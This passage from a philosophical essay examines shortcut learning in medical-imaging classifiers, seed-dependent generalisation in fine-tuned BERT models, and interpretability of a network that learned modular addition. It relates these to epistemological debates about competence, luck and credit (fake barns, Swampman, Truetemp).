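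Accuracy is a poor measure when so few patients are sick, because a model that called every NIH patient healthy would be right 98.8% of the time. Zech and colleagues mainly used the area under the curve, or AUC. The model gives each X-ray a score, and its users choose a threshold above which they count a patient as sick. The curve plots the share of sick patients the model catches against the share of healthy patients it wrongly flags as the threshold falls. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen sick patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

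Suppose two hospitals supply 1,000 pictures each. At the first, 300 patients are sick, and at the second only 10 are. A model flags every picture from the first hospital and none from the second, whatever the lungs look like. There are 310 sick patients and 1,690 healthy ones, which makes 523,900 possible pairs of one sick and one healthy patient:

- In 297,000 pairs (300 × 990), the sick patient is at the first hospital and the healthy one at the second, so the model ranks them correctly.
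- In 7,000 pairs (10 × 700), the sick patient is at the second hospital and the healthy one at the first, so the model ranks them wrongly.
- In the remaining 219,900 pairs, both patients are at the same hospital and the scores tie.

AUC = (297,000 + ½ × 219,900) / 523,900 ≈ 0.78

Within either hospital, the model gives every patient the same score, so its AUC is 0.50 and it tells sick patients from healthy ones no better than chance. Yet its AUC for the two hospitals pooled is higher than the 0.750 that the real NIH network achieved on new NIH X-rays.

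Zech and colleagues made the same calculation for their own data. Ranking the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays solely by each hospital's pneumonia rate gave an AUC of 0.861. The network trained on both collections scored 0.931 on the pooled test X-rays, but only 0.805 on those from Mount Sinai, 0.733 on those from NIH and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Networks trained at a single hospital had scored 0.802 at Mount Sinai and 0.750 at NIH, so pooling the data made the network hardly any better at comparing patients within a hospital. Its high pooled score came largely from pairs of patients at different hospitals, where knowing the hospital is usually enough to rank the two correctly.

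A network trained to recognise the hospital correctly identified 22,050 of 22,062 NIH pictures and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. One clue was a small metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right, which often differed between hospitals. But the network could also identify the hospital without it. When the researchers divided NIH pictures into 49 regions, about 36 of these, on average, were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Another network perfectly separated pictures from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards and its emergency department. The researchers then inspected the pictures and found that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and that the emergency department's pictures had inverted colours.

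A network may be able to detect the hospital without relying on it, so none of this proves that the pneumonia network used it. To test whether it did, Zech and colleagues assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Each set had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and only the division of cases between the hospitals varied. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network scored 0.739 on new pictures from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When 9.9% of the Mount Sinai patients and 0.1% of the NIH patients had pneumonia, it scored 0.899 on new pictures from those hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so its figures could be off by nearly 0.1 either way. Even so, the pattern is hard to explain unless the networks relied more on the hospital when it was more informative.

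### COVID-19 and the markers on the film

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams reported networks that could detect the disease on chest X-rays almost perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt the kind of data those teams had used, combining 408 X-rays of patients with COVID-19, many of them cropped from scientific publications, with 112,120 NIH X-rays of patients without it. Any consistent difference between the two collections therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly. Janizek told the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington's computer science school, that this lets a system learn to recognise data sets without learning anything about the disease.

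DeGrave and colleagues found that the network's AUC was 0.992 on new X-rays from the same two collections but only 0.76 on X-rays from Spain. Since guessing scores 0.5, the network had lost about half of its advantage over guessing. Networks trained on the Spanish data did no better, although the team had expected them to because the Spanish patients with and without COVID-19 came from the same region. These networks' AUC fell from 0.995 on new Spanish X-rays to 0.70 on the mixture of NIH and COVID-19 X-rays that the team had assembled first. Simpler networks showed the same drop. The drop also appeared when the team counted Spanish patients as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease, so it is unlikely that infections that don't show on X-rays were the cause.

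To find out what the networks used, the team mapped the regions that most influenced each answer. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the left and right markers, the corners of the picture and the diaphragm. The team then swapped the markers between pictures of a patient with COVID-19 and a patient without it. In the uninfected patient's picture, the new marker raised the network's odds of COVID-19 from about one in a million to about even. Compared with 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, the markers had a much larger effect than chance would explain. Moving an uninfected patient's shoulders to the top corners of the picture, where they tended to be in the positive collection, also raised the odds.

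Even the 0.76 may overstate the networks' ability to detect the disease. A network can recognise a patient's sex, or whether the X-rays passed through the chest from front to back, at hospitals it has never seen. If either correlates with COVID-19 at both the training and test hospitals, a network that relies on it will pass an external test. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the performance came from real signs of disease. They also found evidence that the networks could have learned such signs. When they trained another kind of network to redraw uninfected patients' X-rays to look like those of infected patients, it changed the lungs as well as the markers.

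### Clever Hans in newer models

Psychologists met this problem long before neural networks existed. In the early 1900s, a Berlin horse called Clever Hans tapped out the answers to sums with his hoof, and a commission of experts was satisfied that he could do arithmetic. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recounts that Hans failed when Oskar Pfungst had people ask him questions whose answers they didn't know. He had been reading small cues in the questioner's posture. Researchers now speak of a Clever Hans effect when a model succeeds by using irrelevant features. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) gives the example of a classifier that identified Alzheimer's disease with nearly 100% accuracy using only the silent parts of speech recordings.

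The effect reaches further in foundation models, large models that other developers adapt to many tasks. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, built a COVID-19 classifier on PubMedCLIP, a medical foundation model. Its accuracy, averaged over infected and uninfected patients, was 88.6%. It was right about every NIH picture, but in a more varied collection it wrongly flagged 40% of the uninfected patients as infected. The researchers found that PubMedCLIP treated pictures of infected patients as similar because they had similar text printed on them. Other classifiers built on PubMedCLIP could have the same problem.

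Models of tissue slides have a comparable weakness, since laboratories stain and scan tissue differently. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) compared ten models by examining, for each image, the 50 others that a model represented as most similar. Cancer type mattered more than medical centre in only one model. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), one could identify the centre with 93–99% accuracy from the output of nine of the ten models, and the models' mistakes tended to come from confusing an image with others from the same centre. The mistakes are the more important finding, because they suggest that users were getting answers that depended on the centre. A later comparison of 20 models found none that was fully robust, and *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) still treats the problem as unsolved.

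*RoentMod* (2025) applied something like Pfungst's method to chest X-rays. It used a generative model to add one disease to an X-ray that had shown none, then checked whether other models changed their estimates for different diseases. All of them did. Adding fluid in the lungs, for example, changed the estimated probability of a hernia. A doctor who sees one disease may reasonably revise the odds of a related one, but has little reason to revise the odds of every other disease on the list.

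Some recent results are less clear. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, studied the diagnosis of collapsed lungs, which doctors often treat by inserting a chest drain. An older network had an AUC of 0.940 for pictures with drains and 0.770 for those without, so it was probably detecting the drain in many cases. A classifier built on MedCLIP, a newer medical model, had a smaller gap, with AUCs of 0.840 and 0.812. Pedersen and colleagues still found patterns inside the model that are typical of shortcuts. When they examined five pictures labelled as having no drain, three had one, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

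### The only real barn in the county

The X-ray networks gave true answers that would have been false at another hospital. Epistemologists have argued for decades about a person in a similar position. The example comes from Carl Ginet, and Alvin Goldman published it in 1976. Henry is driving through the country with his son and points out a barn. Unknown to him, it is the only real barn in the county, because the local people have replaced the rest with fakes. He would have been wrong if he had pointed to any of the others.

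Pritchard thinks it is obvious that Henry doesn't know he is looking at a barn. He uses the case against Sosa and Greco, whose theories seem to count Henry as knowing because he is right through good eyesight. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers reply that Henry's belief isn't apt, so Sosa's theory also implies that he doesn't know. Others, including William Lycan and John Turri, say that he does know.

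Most people outside philosophy seem to agree with Lycan and Turri. Colaço, Buckwalter and colleagues (2014), in *Epistemic Intuitions in Fake-Barn Thought Experiments*, found that members of the public generally attributed knowledge in such cases, though less readily than in ordinary ones. Older participants were less willing than younger ones. Other surveys have also found that most people attribute knowledge. Surveys can't settle whether Henry knows, but these results undermine the claim that he obviously doesn't.

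We can compare Henry with a classifier without settling that question. In an ordinary county, Henry would be right about nearly every barn, because he can tell barns from silos, horses and empty fields, but someone has filled this county with things designed to fool him. The model that flags every picture from the first hospital can't detect pneumonia anywhere. It scored well only because the pictures happened to come from two hospitals with very different patients. Henry would give a different answer if we replaced the barn with a silo, whereas the model would still flag the picture if we replaced the patient's diseased lungs with healthy ones.

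The model is more like a driver who can't tell a barn from a shed and says "barn" whenever he sees a white fence. In a county where farmers put white fences only around barns, he would usually be right. Even those who think Henry knows would have little reason to credit this driver with recognising barns. The fake-barn dispute is about whether bad surroundings can spoil the exercise of a real ability, so it doesn't support crediting the model.

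The networks that Zech and colleagues trained are a less extreme case. They scored between about 0.73 and 0.81 on X-rays from a single hospital, which a mark common to all of that hospital's X-rays can't explain. Differences between wards may explain some of it, but the networks had probably also learned something about lungs. If so, some of their correct answers can be credited to them, though far fewer than the pooled score of 0.931 suggests.

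### Competence at a home hospital

A defender of the model could say that every ability has limits, as eyesight does in the dark. Perhaps the model is competent at the hospitals that supplied its training data, and it is unfair to judge it anywhere else. Grote and colleagues describe a related proposal by Buijsman, that a process need be reliable only in a local range of circumstances, provided the range is wide enough that the connection between input and output is not accidental.

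In the worked example, however, the local setting where the model does well is a pool of X-rays from two hospitals, and no doctor treats that combined group of patients. Recognising the hospital doesn't help a doctor at the first hospital, and among her own patients the model's AUC is 0.50, no better than chance. The model therefore fails even by the local standard, if "local" means the hospital where someone would use it.

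The defence works better when a mark distinguishes patients within one hospital. At Mount Sinai, 41.1% of patients who had portable X-rays on the wards had pneumonia, compared with 32.8% in the emergency department. A network that recognised the ward's scanner would therefore do slightly better than guessing. Using such information is not irrational. Doctors also expect more disease in some groups than in others, and DeGrave accepted that a system which inferred a higher risk of COVID-19 from a patient's age would not be wrong as such. One could credit the network with estimating how common pneumonia is among patients like this one. But the doctor usually has that estimate already, and she orders the X-ray to find out what is in this patient's lungs.

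Competence of this kind is also easy to lose. If Mount Sinai bought the same scanners for both departments, the network's advantage could disappear, even though its weights and the patients' lungs would be unchanged. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a set of methods for detecting shortcuts, has produced evidence that a shortcut's strength depends on the institution and the patient group as well as the type of imaging.

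If competence were entirely relative to surroundings, Henry would lose his ability to recognise barns when he entered the county of fakes and regain it when he left, with no change in his eyes or brain. Sosa avoids this odd result by tying competence to appropriately normal conditions, wherever the performer is. We can then say that Henry keeps his ability in the county of fakes and that the model never had the ability we wanted. But we still need a way to decide which conditions are normal for each ability.

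### Two descriptions of the same process

The dispute about home hospitals is an instance of the generality problem, the difficulty of choosing which type of process to judge. The problem arises because only a type of process can have a success rate, and every particular process belongs to many types. When a network flags an image from Mount Sinai, it is reading an X-ray, it may be detecting signs of which hospital the image came from, and it is doing calculations on a picture shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels. These descriptions can all be true at once, but the types of process they describe have different success rates.

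In the worked example, reading hospital marks identifies the hospital perfectly, but as a way to detect pneumonia it has an AUC of 0.78 on the pooled pictures and 0.50 within one hospital. The type "reading chest X-rays" covers good radiologists as well as bad networks, so its success rate is little evidence about this model. A type as narrow as "reading this picture on this occasion" doesn't help either, because it has only one member and its success rate must be 100% or 0%. Reliabilism needs a type somewhere in between, and the theory alone doesn't determine which one.

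Causal tests can rule out some descriptions of what a network does. If covering the lungs makes no difference to a network's performance, "reading the lungs" is a false description, however well the network scores. Haynes and colleagues ran this test on COVID-19 networks. Some networks first trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs did just as well with the lungs hidden, while those first trained on other chest X-rays relied less on areas outside the lungs. DeGrave and colleagues ran the same sort of test by swapping markers, as did Zech and colleagues by varying pneumonia rates. These tests are better evidence than finding a shortcut in the data, since a network may not use the shortcut. But a causal test only identifies what the output depends on, not whether depending on that feature is a fault.

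Whether we can credit a network with an ability depends on the task. Doctors everywhere use chest drains, so a network that detects drains could find treated cases of collapsed lung at hospital after hospital, and would pass an external test that included enough of them. Zech and colleagues point out that in an emergency department it might miss patients with collapsed lungs who had not yet had a drain. These are the patients for whom a diagnosis matters most. The network therefore lacks the ability to find undiagnosed disease, even though its record may be excellent. It may still be able to sort an archive by treatment, and users who want it for that task can credit it with that ability.

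We still have to decide how wide a range of conditions the ability must cover. A hospital that builds a network for its own patients can reasonably require a narrower range than a company that sells one worldwide. Designers can extend the range by stopping a network from relying on a known shortcut. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) describes a pneumonia network trained so that its answers did not depend on the direction from which the X-rays passed through the chest. This network did better than a standard one on images from outside hospitals.

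People who agree about all of this may still disagree about whether a particular network can detect pneumonia. Suppose it reads adults' chest X-rays well at every hospital but fails with children's. One doctor says that it can detect pneumonia, and another says that it can't. They could agree about how the network works, when it succeeds, and even that it can detect pneumonia in adults. A network that relies on hospital marks is different, because recognising a hospital doesn't count as detecting a lung infection under any reasonable range of conditions.

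## Identical test scores from a hundred training runs

The pneumonia networks learned to use the hospital as a cue because doing so lowered their training error. But sometimes a shortcut and a better rule lower the error equally, and which one a network learns depends on chance. A number called the seed fixes the random starting weights and the order of the training examples, so changing only the seed produces a different trained model. If one seed produces a model with the better rule, one could ask whether that model's later successes are just luck.

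### One hundred copies of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times on the same collection of sentence pairs, called MNLI. BERT is a language model that Google had released the year before, already trained on a large body of text, and fine-tuning means training it further. Every run began with the same BERT weights. The runs differed only in the starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT and in the order of the training examples.

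Each pair in MNLI has a premise and a hypothesis. The model has to label each pair as entailment (if the premise is true, the hypothesis must be too), contradiction, or neither. For example, "Finally she turned back to him" entails "She turned to him".

On 9,815 new pairs from MNLI, all 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs. All 100 runs labeled 6,526 pairs correctly and another 526 incorrectly.

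McCoy and colleagues then used HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its own words. This fails when the hypothesis swaps the subject and the object:

- Premise: The doctor visited the lawyer.
- Hypothesis: The lawyer visited the doctor.

The hypothesis doesn't follow, but a model that only compares words will answer that it does. The runs' accuracy on pairs like this one ranged from 0.0% to 66.2% and averaged 19%.

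The best run's 66.2% on the swapped pairs was not the result of guessing, although HANS has only two labels, entailed and not entailed, and random guessing would be right about half the time. Every run scored at least 93% on pairs where comparing words gives the right answer. The best run therefore rejected about two thirds of the swapped pairs while rejecting no more than about 7% of the pairs it should have accepted, whereas random guessing would reject both kinds at about the same rate. The worst run accepted every swapped pair.

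Even the best run handled only part of English grammar correctly. No run scored above 4% on passive sentences. The models nearly always labeled "The senators were helped by the managers" as entailing "The senators helped the managers". Accuracy on some other constructions varied as widely across runs as it did on the swaps. It ranged from 4% to 76% for premises such as "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors".

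McCoy and colleagues think that training can end at many different local minima, sets of weights from which any small step makes the error worse. If several of these are about equally good on MNLI, the seed determines which one a run reaches. Later work supports this explanation. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues found that the runs that did fairly well on the word-overlap pairs and the runs that failed lie in separate basins, with a region of higher error between them. The runs therefore differ in their weights as well as their scores, so the better runs' success has a basis in the models themselves, as Sosa's definition of competence requires.

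### Many models that fit equally well

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues named the general problem "underspecification" in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). A training pipeline is the whole procedure that turns data into a tested model. It is underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data. The equation *x* + *y* = 10 is underspecified in the same way, because many pairs of numbers satisfy it and it provides no basis for choosing between them.

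Let *R*(*f*) be the average error of a model *f* on the training distribution, and let *F*\* be the set of models the pipeline could return for which *R*(*f*) is close to its lowest value. If the engineers test only for *R*, they get an arbitrary member of *F*\*. Some members may use the features that matter to the task while others use shortcuts. To tell them apart, engineers need stress tests, which use inputs chosen to check a particular behaviour. HANS is one, and others compare a model's accuracy for different groups of people, or alter an input slightly and check whether the output changes as it should.

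Models can also learn shortcuts without underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues mention a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on ink marks that surgeons had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. The ink carried information about the diagnosis that the skin might not, so the model with the lowest error would use it, whatever the seed. Hospital marks in the pooled pneumonia data were similar. With underspecification, the shortcut doesn't give lower error than the alternatives, so models from different seeds can fail in different ways.

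D'Amour and colleagues looked for this pattern in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from patients' records, and found it in all four. Changing the seed hardly affected scores on the ordinary test but did affect results on the stress tests. This is partly good news, because engineers can select a model that does better on the stress tests without giving up accuracy, if it scores as well as the others on the ordinary test.

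### Seeds in newer models

BERT is small by current standards, but seeds still make a difference. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) varied only the seed when fine-tuning a language model. On a 1,000-question test, the choice of questions alone gives a margin of error of ±3.4 percentage points, but the paper found that the variation between training runs was roughly twice as large. In this case, even the ordinary test score depended on the seed.

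*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) is closer to the BERT study. It fine-tuned models on the same instructions with three different seeds, then measured their cognitive biases, the systematic errors of judgement that psychologists first studied in people. For some biases, the score was near zero with one seed and much higher with another. Scores on a general-knowledge test varied slightly less. Three seeds are too few to show how common such differences are, but the results show that models fine-tuned on the same data can differ in their biases.

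Other abilities depend much less on the seed. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) tested how well models had learned various grammatical rules, comparing three seeds in each of 3,264 conditions. Most results varied little between seeds. The seeds disagreed more on a few rules, which the models also tended to have learned less well, with average accuracy of about 75% in two examples. This suggests that the seed matters most when an ability is only half learned, as BERT's grasp of subject and object was.

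### Luck in gaining an ability and luck in using it

Suppose, as a clearer case than BERT's best run, that one seed produces a model that rejects nearly all swapped pairs because its output depends on which noun is the subject. Call this the grammar run. Another seed produces the overlap run, which only compares words. Both score 84% on MNLI. The grammar run correctly answers that "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't entail "The lawyer visited the doctor", but most other seeds would have produced a model that got this wrong.

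The luck here is acquisition luck, which differs from luck in using an ability. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) illustrates the second kind. Language models usually choose each piece of their answer partly at random, so the same model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. *A Sober Look* ran nine models 20 times each on sets of mathematics problems, changing only the seed for these choices. The standard deviation of the scores was between 5 and 15 percentage points. Some of the tests were very short, and on one with 30 problems a single answer was worth more than three points. A model that solves a problem once in ten attempts was lucky on the attempt that worked. In the grammar run, the seed was used only during training, before the model answered anything.

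Standard credit theories usually tolerate luck in how someone came to have an ability. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an archer who narrowly escapes being drugged before a competition can still shoot aptly, like Sosa's drunken hunter. The grammar run also gets credit under Greco's question about what best explains a success. It answered correctly because its output depends on who visited whom, while the seed explains why the engineers have this model and not another one. Similarly, a violinist's good performance isn't a fluke just because she took up the instrument after a neighbour left one behind.

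Whether an answer is safe depends on how we describe the method. If the method is to use this particular model, the answer is safe, since the model would also be right about similar pairs. If the method is to fine-tune BERT with any seed and use whatever comes out, the answer is unsafe. The first description is right for judging the model, and the second for judging the engineers' recipe. Engineers who used the grammar run without a stress test were therefore lucky, although the model's correct answers are not due to luck.

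McCoy and colleagues' best run deserves less credit than the imaginary one because its ability is weak, not because it came from a lucky seed. Sosa's definition requires a competence to make success very likely in normal conditions, and getting about two thirds of simple swaps right hardly meets that standard.

### Whether an ability needs the right history

Some philosophers think that an ability's origin does matter. One of their main examples is the man whose brain lesion gives him the true belief that he has a brain lesion. The example is Alvin Plantinga's, and he took it to show that a reliable process isn't enough for knowledge. The process must also be working as it is supposed to. This view is called proper functionalism. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proper Functionalism*, Plantinga proposed, as a first approximation, that a belief has what it takes to turn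 truth into knowledge if it meets four conditions:

- The faculties that produced it are working properly.
- Those faculties are aimed at producing true beliefs.
- Their design is good, so that beliefs formed in this way in a suitable environment are very likely to be true.
- The believer is in that sort of environment.

Plantinga later added another condition to deal with Gettier cases. He thinks the design comes from God, but other proper functionalists, including Ruth Millikan and Peter Graham, appeal to natural selection.

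The usual objection to the view that knowledge requires a design is Swampman. In a story by Donald Davidson, lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and destroys Davidson, who is standing nearby. By accident, it also rearranges the tree's molecules into an exact copy of him, which walks off and talks just as Davidson would have. Nobody designed Swampman and he has no ancestors, but Sosa argued that he could have knowledge soon after his creation, if not immediately.

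Other cases suggest that a fault can improve on a design. Richard Feldman imagines Igor, a creature who jumps to general conclusions from a single example because his makers left out a component. A brain lesion then makes him look for several examples first. He is no longer working as designed, but his conclusions seem better supported. Greco cites a real case from the neurologist Oliver Sacks, of autistic twins who could see at a glance that 111 matches had fallen from a box. The twins could also apparently tell whether a six- or eight-digit number was prime. Plantinga replied that they had no concept of multiplication, so they may not have understood what a prime number is, and may not have had beliefs about primes.

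*Proper Functionalism and the Organizational Theory of Functions* (Graham 2023) answers the Swampman objection by allowing functions to arise in more ways. When Swampman is created, his memories are false and he hasn't yet seen anything or reasoned about it, so Graham doubts that he knows anything at that point. As Swampman deals with the world, he tries things and keeps doing what works. On some accounts, a habit that persists because of its good effects acquires a function. So by the time Swampman clearly knows things, his faculties may have functions.

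Training a model looks a lot like this kind of learning. The final model answers as it does because answering that way fitted the labels. The grammar run can therefore have a function despite its lucky seed, but so can the overlap run, because comparing words fitted the labels equally well. Graham distinguishes working normally from fulfilling a function. A car on a mechanic's lift may be working normally, but it can't take anyone anywhere. By that standard, the overlap run is working normally when it accepts a swapped pair, and it errs only because the pair is outside its normal conditions. Since both runs were trained successfully, their training history doesn't distinguish them, and we still have to know how each one reaches its answers.

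Graham's and Sosa's accounts disagree about a model that was never trained. Suppose a faulty disk fills a file with random numbers that happen to match the grammar run's weights exactly. The file would work as a model and give the same answers. On Graham's account, it would have no function at first, though it might acquire one if engineers kept it because it worked. On Sosa's account, it would have the grammar run's competence from the start. Sosa's answer is more plausible about what a success is attributable to, because the weights explain the answers equally well in both cases.

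Boyce and Moon, in *In Defense of Proper Functionalism*, argue against treating such duplicates alike. Billy, a human infant, has a birth defect that makes him believe that red balls stop existing when they roll behind a screen. Zork is an infant of another species, on a planet where red balls really do vanish when an observer loses sight of them, and his species naturally forms the same belief. Aliens take Billy to Zork's planet, where the two infants watch the same ball disappear behind a screen. Both now believe, correctly, that it no longer exists. Boyce and Moon think that only Zork knows that the ball no longer exists, even if the processes in the two infants' brains are identical.

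Sosa could reply that vanishing balls are not part of the normal conditions for a human being. Boyce and Moon answer that if competence depends on what is normal for a species, Sosa's theory has become a version of theirs. They have a point, since Sosa needs some account of normal conditions and history is one place to look for it. But Billy's case differs from the grammar run. His belief is true only because his defect happens to suit the planet where the aliens took him. The model in the grammar run needs no such coincidence to be right, because the right answer depends on who visited whom, wherever the sentences come from. The model was lucky to get the rule, but the rule would be a good one however the model had got it.

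### Truetemp and cognitive integration

In a third example, from Keith Lehrer, someone has put an implant in Mr Truetemp's brain that gives him accurate thoughts about the temperature. He doesn't know about the implant or why he keeps thinking about temperature, but he accepts the thoughts anyway. Unlike the thermometer in Pritchard's example of Temp, the implant detects the temperature. Lehrer still thinks that Truetemp's beliefs are unjustified, and many philosophers agree.

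Graham excludes Truetemp by requiring that a person acquire a process in a way that gives it a function for that person. The implant may have a function for its designers, but its presence is an accident from Truetemp's point of view. Greco and Daniel Breyer instead consider how the process fits with the rest of the mind, which they call cognitive integration. Greco gives the same diagnosis of the man with the lesion, whose problem is that the process is isolated from his other ways of forming beliefs, not that he is unhealthy.

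*The Structure of Cognitive Agency* (Breyer, 2015) develops this into an account of when a belief is a person's own. The belief must come from a mechanism that is attuned to the truth, works together with the person's other mechanisms, and responds to evidence against its results. The person must also be trying to believe the truth and must not find the mechanism alien. *System Reliabilism and basic beliefs* (Palermos, 2021) emphasises correction, requiring both that nothing in the person's mind counts against a belief and that the rest of the system is capable of overturning it.

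Bayer (2014), in *Belief Ownership without Authorship*, criticises an earlier version of these accounts, on which people own a belief if they once took responsibility for the mechanism behind it. He imagines that Truetemp learns about the implant and its reliability, but scientists then erase his memory of this and he goes back to accepting the thoughts without question. Truetemp once took responsibility for the implant, but the beliefs no longer seem to be his own. An account based on the mechanism's current integration can handle this case more easily. *Reliabilism, truetemp and new perceptual faculties* argues that Lehrer's story leaves out too much and so misleads readers about Truetemp's situation. Whether the implant is integrated does seem to depend on details the story doesn't give.

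Whether the lucky run deserves credit depends on how its ability is integrated into the system, not on the seed. Fine-tuning changed BERT's weights as well as the classifier's, so the grammar run's ability is not an attachment like Truetemp's implant. A closer parallel to Truetemp would be an overlap run to which engineers had added a grammar-checking program that overruled it on swapped pairs. The combined system would then get those pairs right because of the added program, and the overlap run would deserve no credit for those answers.

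Integration also comes in degrees. BERT's best run could often tell subject from object in active sentences, but it failed almost completely on passive ones. A person with such a gap would seem to have learned a trick for some sentences rather than a general grasp of who did what. The imaginary grammar run could be better integrated, but it would still fail Palermos's stricter test if nothing in the model could overturn a wrong label. The stricter requirements are about when a person is justified in believing something, but we can credit a model with a correct answer if the ability belongs to the model and explains the answer.

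### What the shared score leaves open

An evaluator who sees only the MNLI score is in a worse position than any of these theories suggests, because she can't tell which run she has. Let *G* mean that a model is a grammar run, *O* that it is an overlap run, and *s* that it scored 84%. Bayes' theorem gives the odds after seeing the score:

P(*G* | *s*) / P(*O* | *s*) = [P(*s* | *G*) / P(*s* | *O*)] × [P(*G*) / P(*O*)]

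If both kinds of run are equally likely to score 84%, the fraction in the first brackets on the right is 1 and the odds don't change. If one run in ten is a grammar run, the chance that a run scoring 84% is one of them is still one in ten. Another decimal place in the score would hardly help, because the best and worst of McCoy and colleagues' runs were only 1.2 points apart, and with 9,815 test pairs Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 1.4 points either way for a single score.

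She also can't rely on picking the highest scorer. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) fine-tuned the smaller of two versions of BERT 1,000 times on another sentence task. The top 15% of runs on one held-out set scored only 0.09 percentage points above average on a second set, so most of their apparent advantage was noise. The larger version's results varied more between runs and agreed better across the two sets. Picking its best run would have worked better, but only for the ability that the ordinary test measured.

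A stress test such as HANS would identify the grammar run if someone had thought of the shortcut in advance, but the result would apply only to that run. Many researchers have looked at only one run. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) cites a review of 85 papers on language processing. More than half had potentially misused random seeds, including 24 that had used a single fixed seed. A company that retrains a stress-tested model from the same starting point with a new seed has to repeat the stress test, even if the data and the ordinary score are unchanged.

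## Small networks whose learned method can be inspected

Whether the grammar run deserves credit depends on how it reaches its answers, which its test score doesn't show. One way to find out is to look inside the model, at what Sosa calls the seat of a competence. The calculation there is usually too large for anyone to follow. But researchers have analyzed a few small networks trained on tasks with simple, exact rules, and in one case they could write down the method the network had learned.

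### Addition on a clock with 113 hours

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind large language models, to add numbers modulo 113. This is like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours. Just as five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, 100 + 50 is 37, because the count restarts from 0 at 113. They gave the network each number as an arbitrary symbol, so it started with no information that 51 comes after 50.

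The team trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs and tested it on the rest. It soon answered every training pair correctly but did badly on the others. The team kept training it, and after about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on the unseen ones rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

A lookup table would also be perfect on the training pairs, but it could only guess at the unseen ones and would get about 1 in 113 of them right, or 0.9%. A rule for adding gets both kinds right, so the network's score on unseen pairs shows that it isn't just using a table. The score doesn't show which rule the network uses, so the team examined the weights.

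They found that the network turns addition into rotation. Give each number *a* the angle *wa* on a circle, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and *k* is a whole number. Counting from 0 to 113 then makes exactly *k* full turns, so 113 falls on the same point as 0, as it should on this clock. The calculation has four steps:

1. The network converts *a* and *b* into points on the circle, stored as cos(*wa*), sin(*wa*), cos(*wb*) and sin(*wb*).
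2. It combines the two rotations, using cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*) and sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*).
3. For each possible answer *c*, it computes cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)) = cos(*w*(*a*+*b*))cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a*+*b*))sin(*wc*). This reaches its highest value, 1, when *c* is the right answer.
4. It does this for five values of *k* (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), adds up the results for each *c*, and gives the *c* with the highest total.

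With only one value of *k*, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. For 100 + 50, the right answer is 37, so 45 is eight too high. With *k* = 14, eight steps make 112/113 of a turn, so 45 scores 0.998 and 37 scores 1. With the other four values of *k*, the answer 45 scores −0.99, 0.82, 0.99 and −0.42. If all five values count equally, 45 totals about 1.4 and 37 totals 5.

### Testing the recovered method

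A pattern in the weights may not affect the network's output, so the team also altered the network and measured the effect. Of the 512 units in its middle layer, 433 closely followed a simple formula made of waves of a single frequency. Replacing their values with the formula's left accuracy unchanged. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output greatly increased the error, while removing everything else reduced it by 70%. When the team blocked the ten signals that carry the sines and cosines of the five frequencies, the network did worse than uniform guessing.

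This is unusually direct evidence that the system itself has a competence. The network correctly outputs 37 for 100 + 50 because it combines the two rotations, and the same calculation would give 38 for 100 + 51. That calculation is what best explains the success, in Greco's sense, and the choice of test pairs plays no part in the explanation.

The result doesn't show how other networks add. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) found the same method in a recurrent network, a different type of network, and confirmed by altering its weights that its accuracy depended on the frequencies. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports earlier findings that changing the training settings could produce a qualitatively different mechanism. Networks that use different methods can all deserve credit for adding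 correctly, just as people can whether they add on their fingers or in columns. Because the methods can differ, researchers have to examine each network, and Nanda and colleagues needed a great deal of manual work to analyse a very small one.

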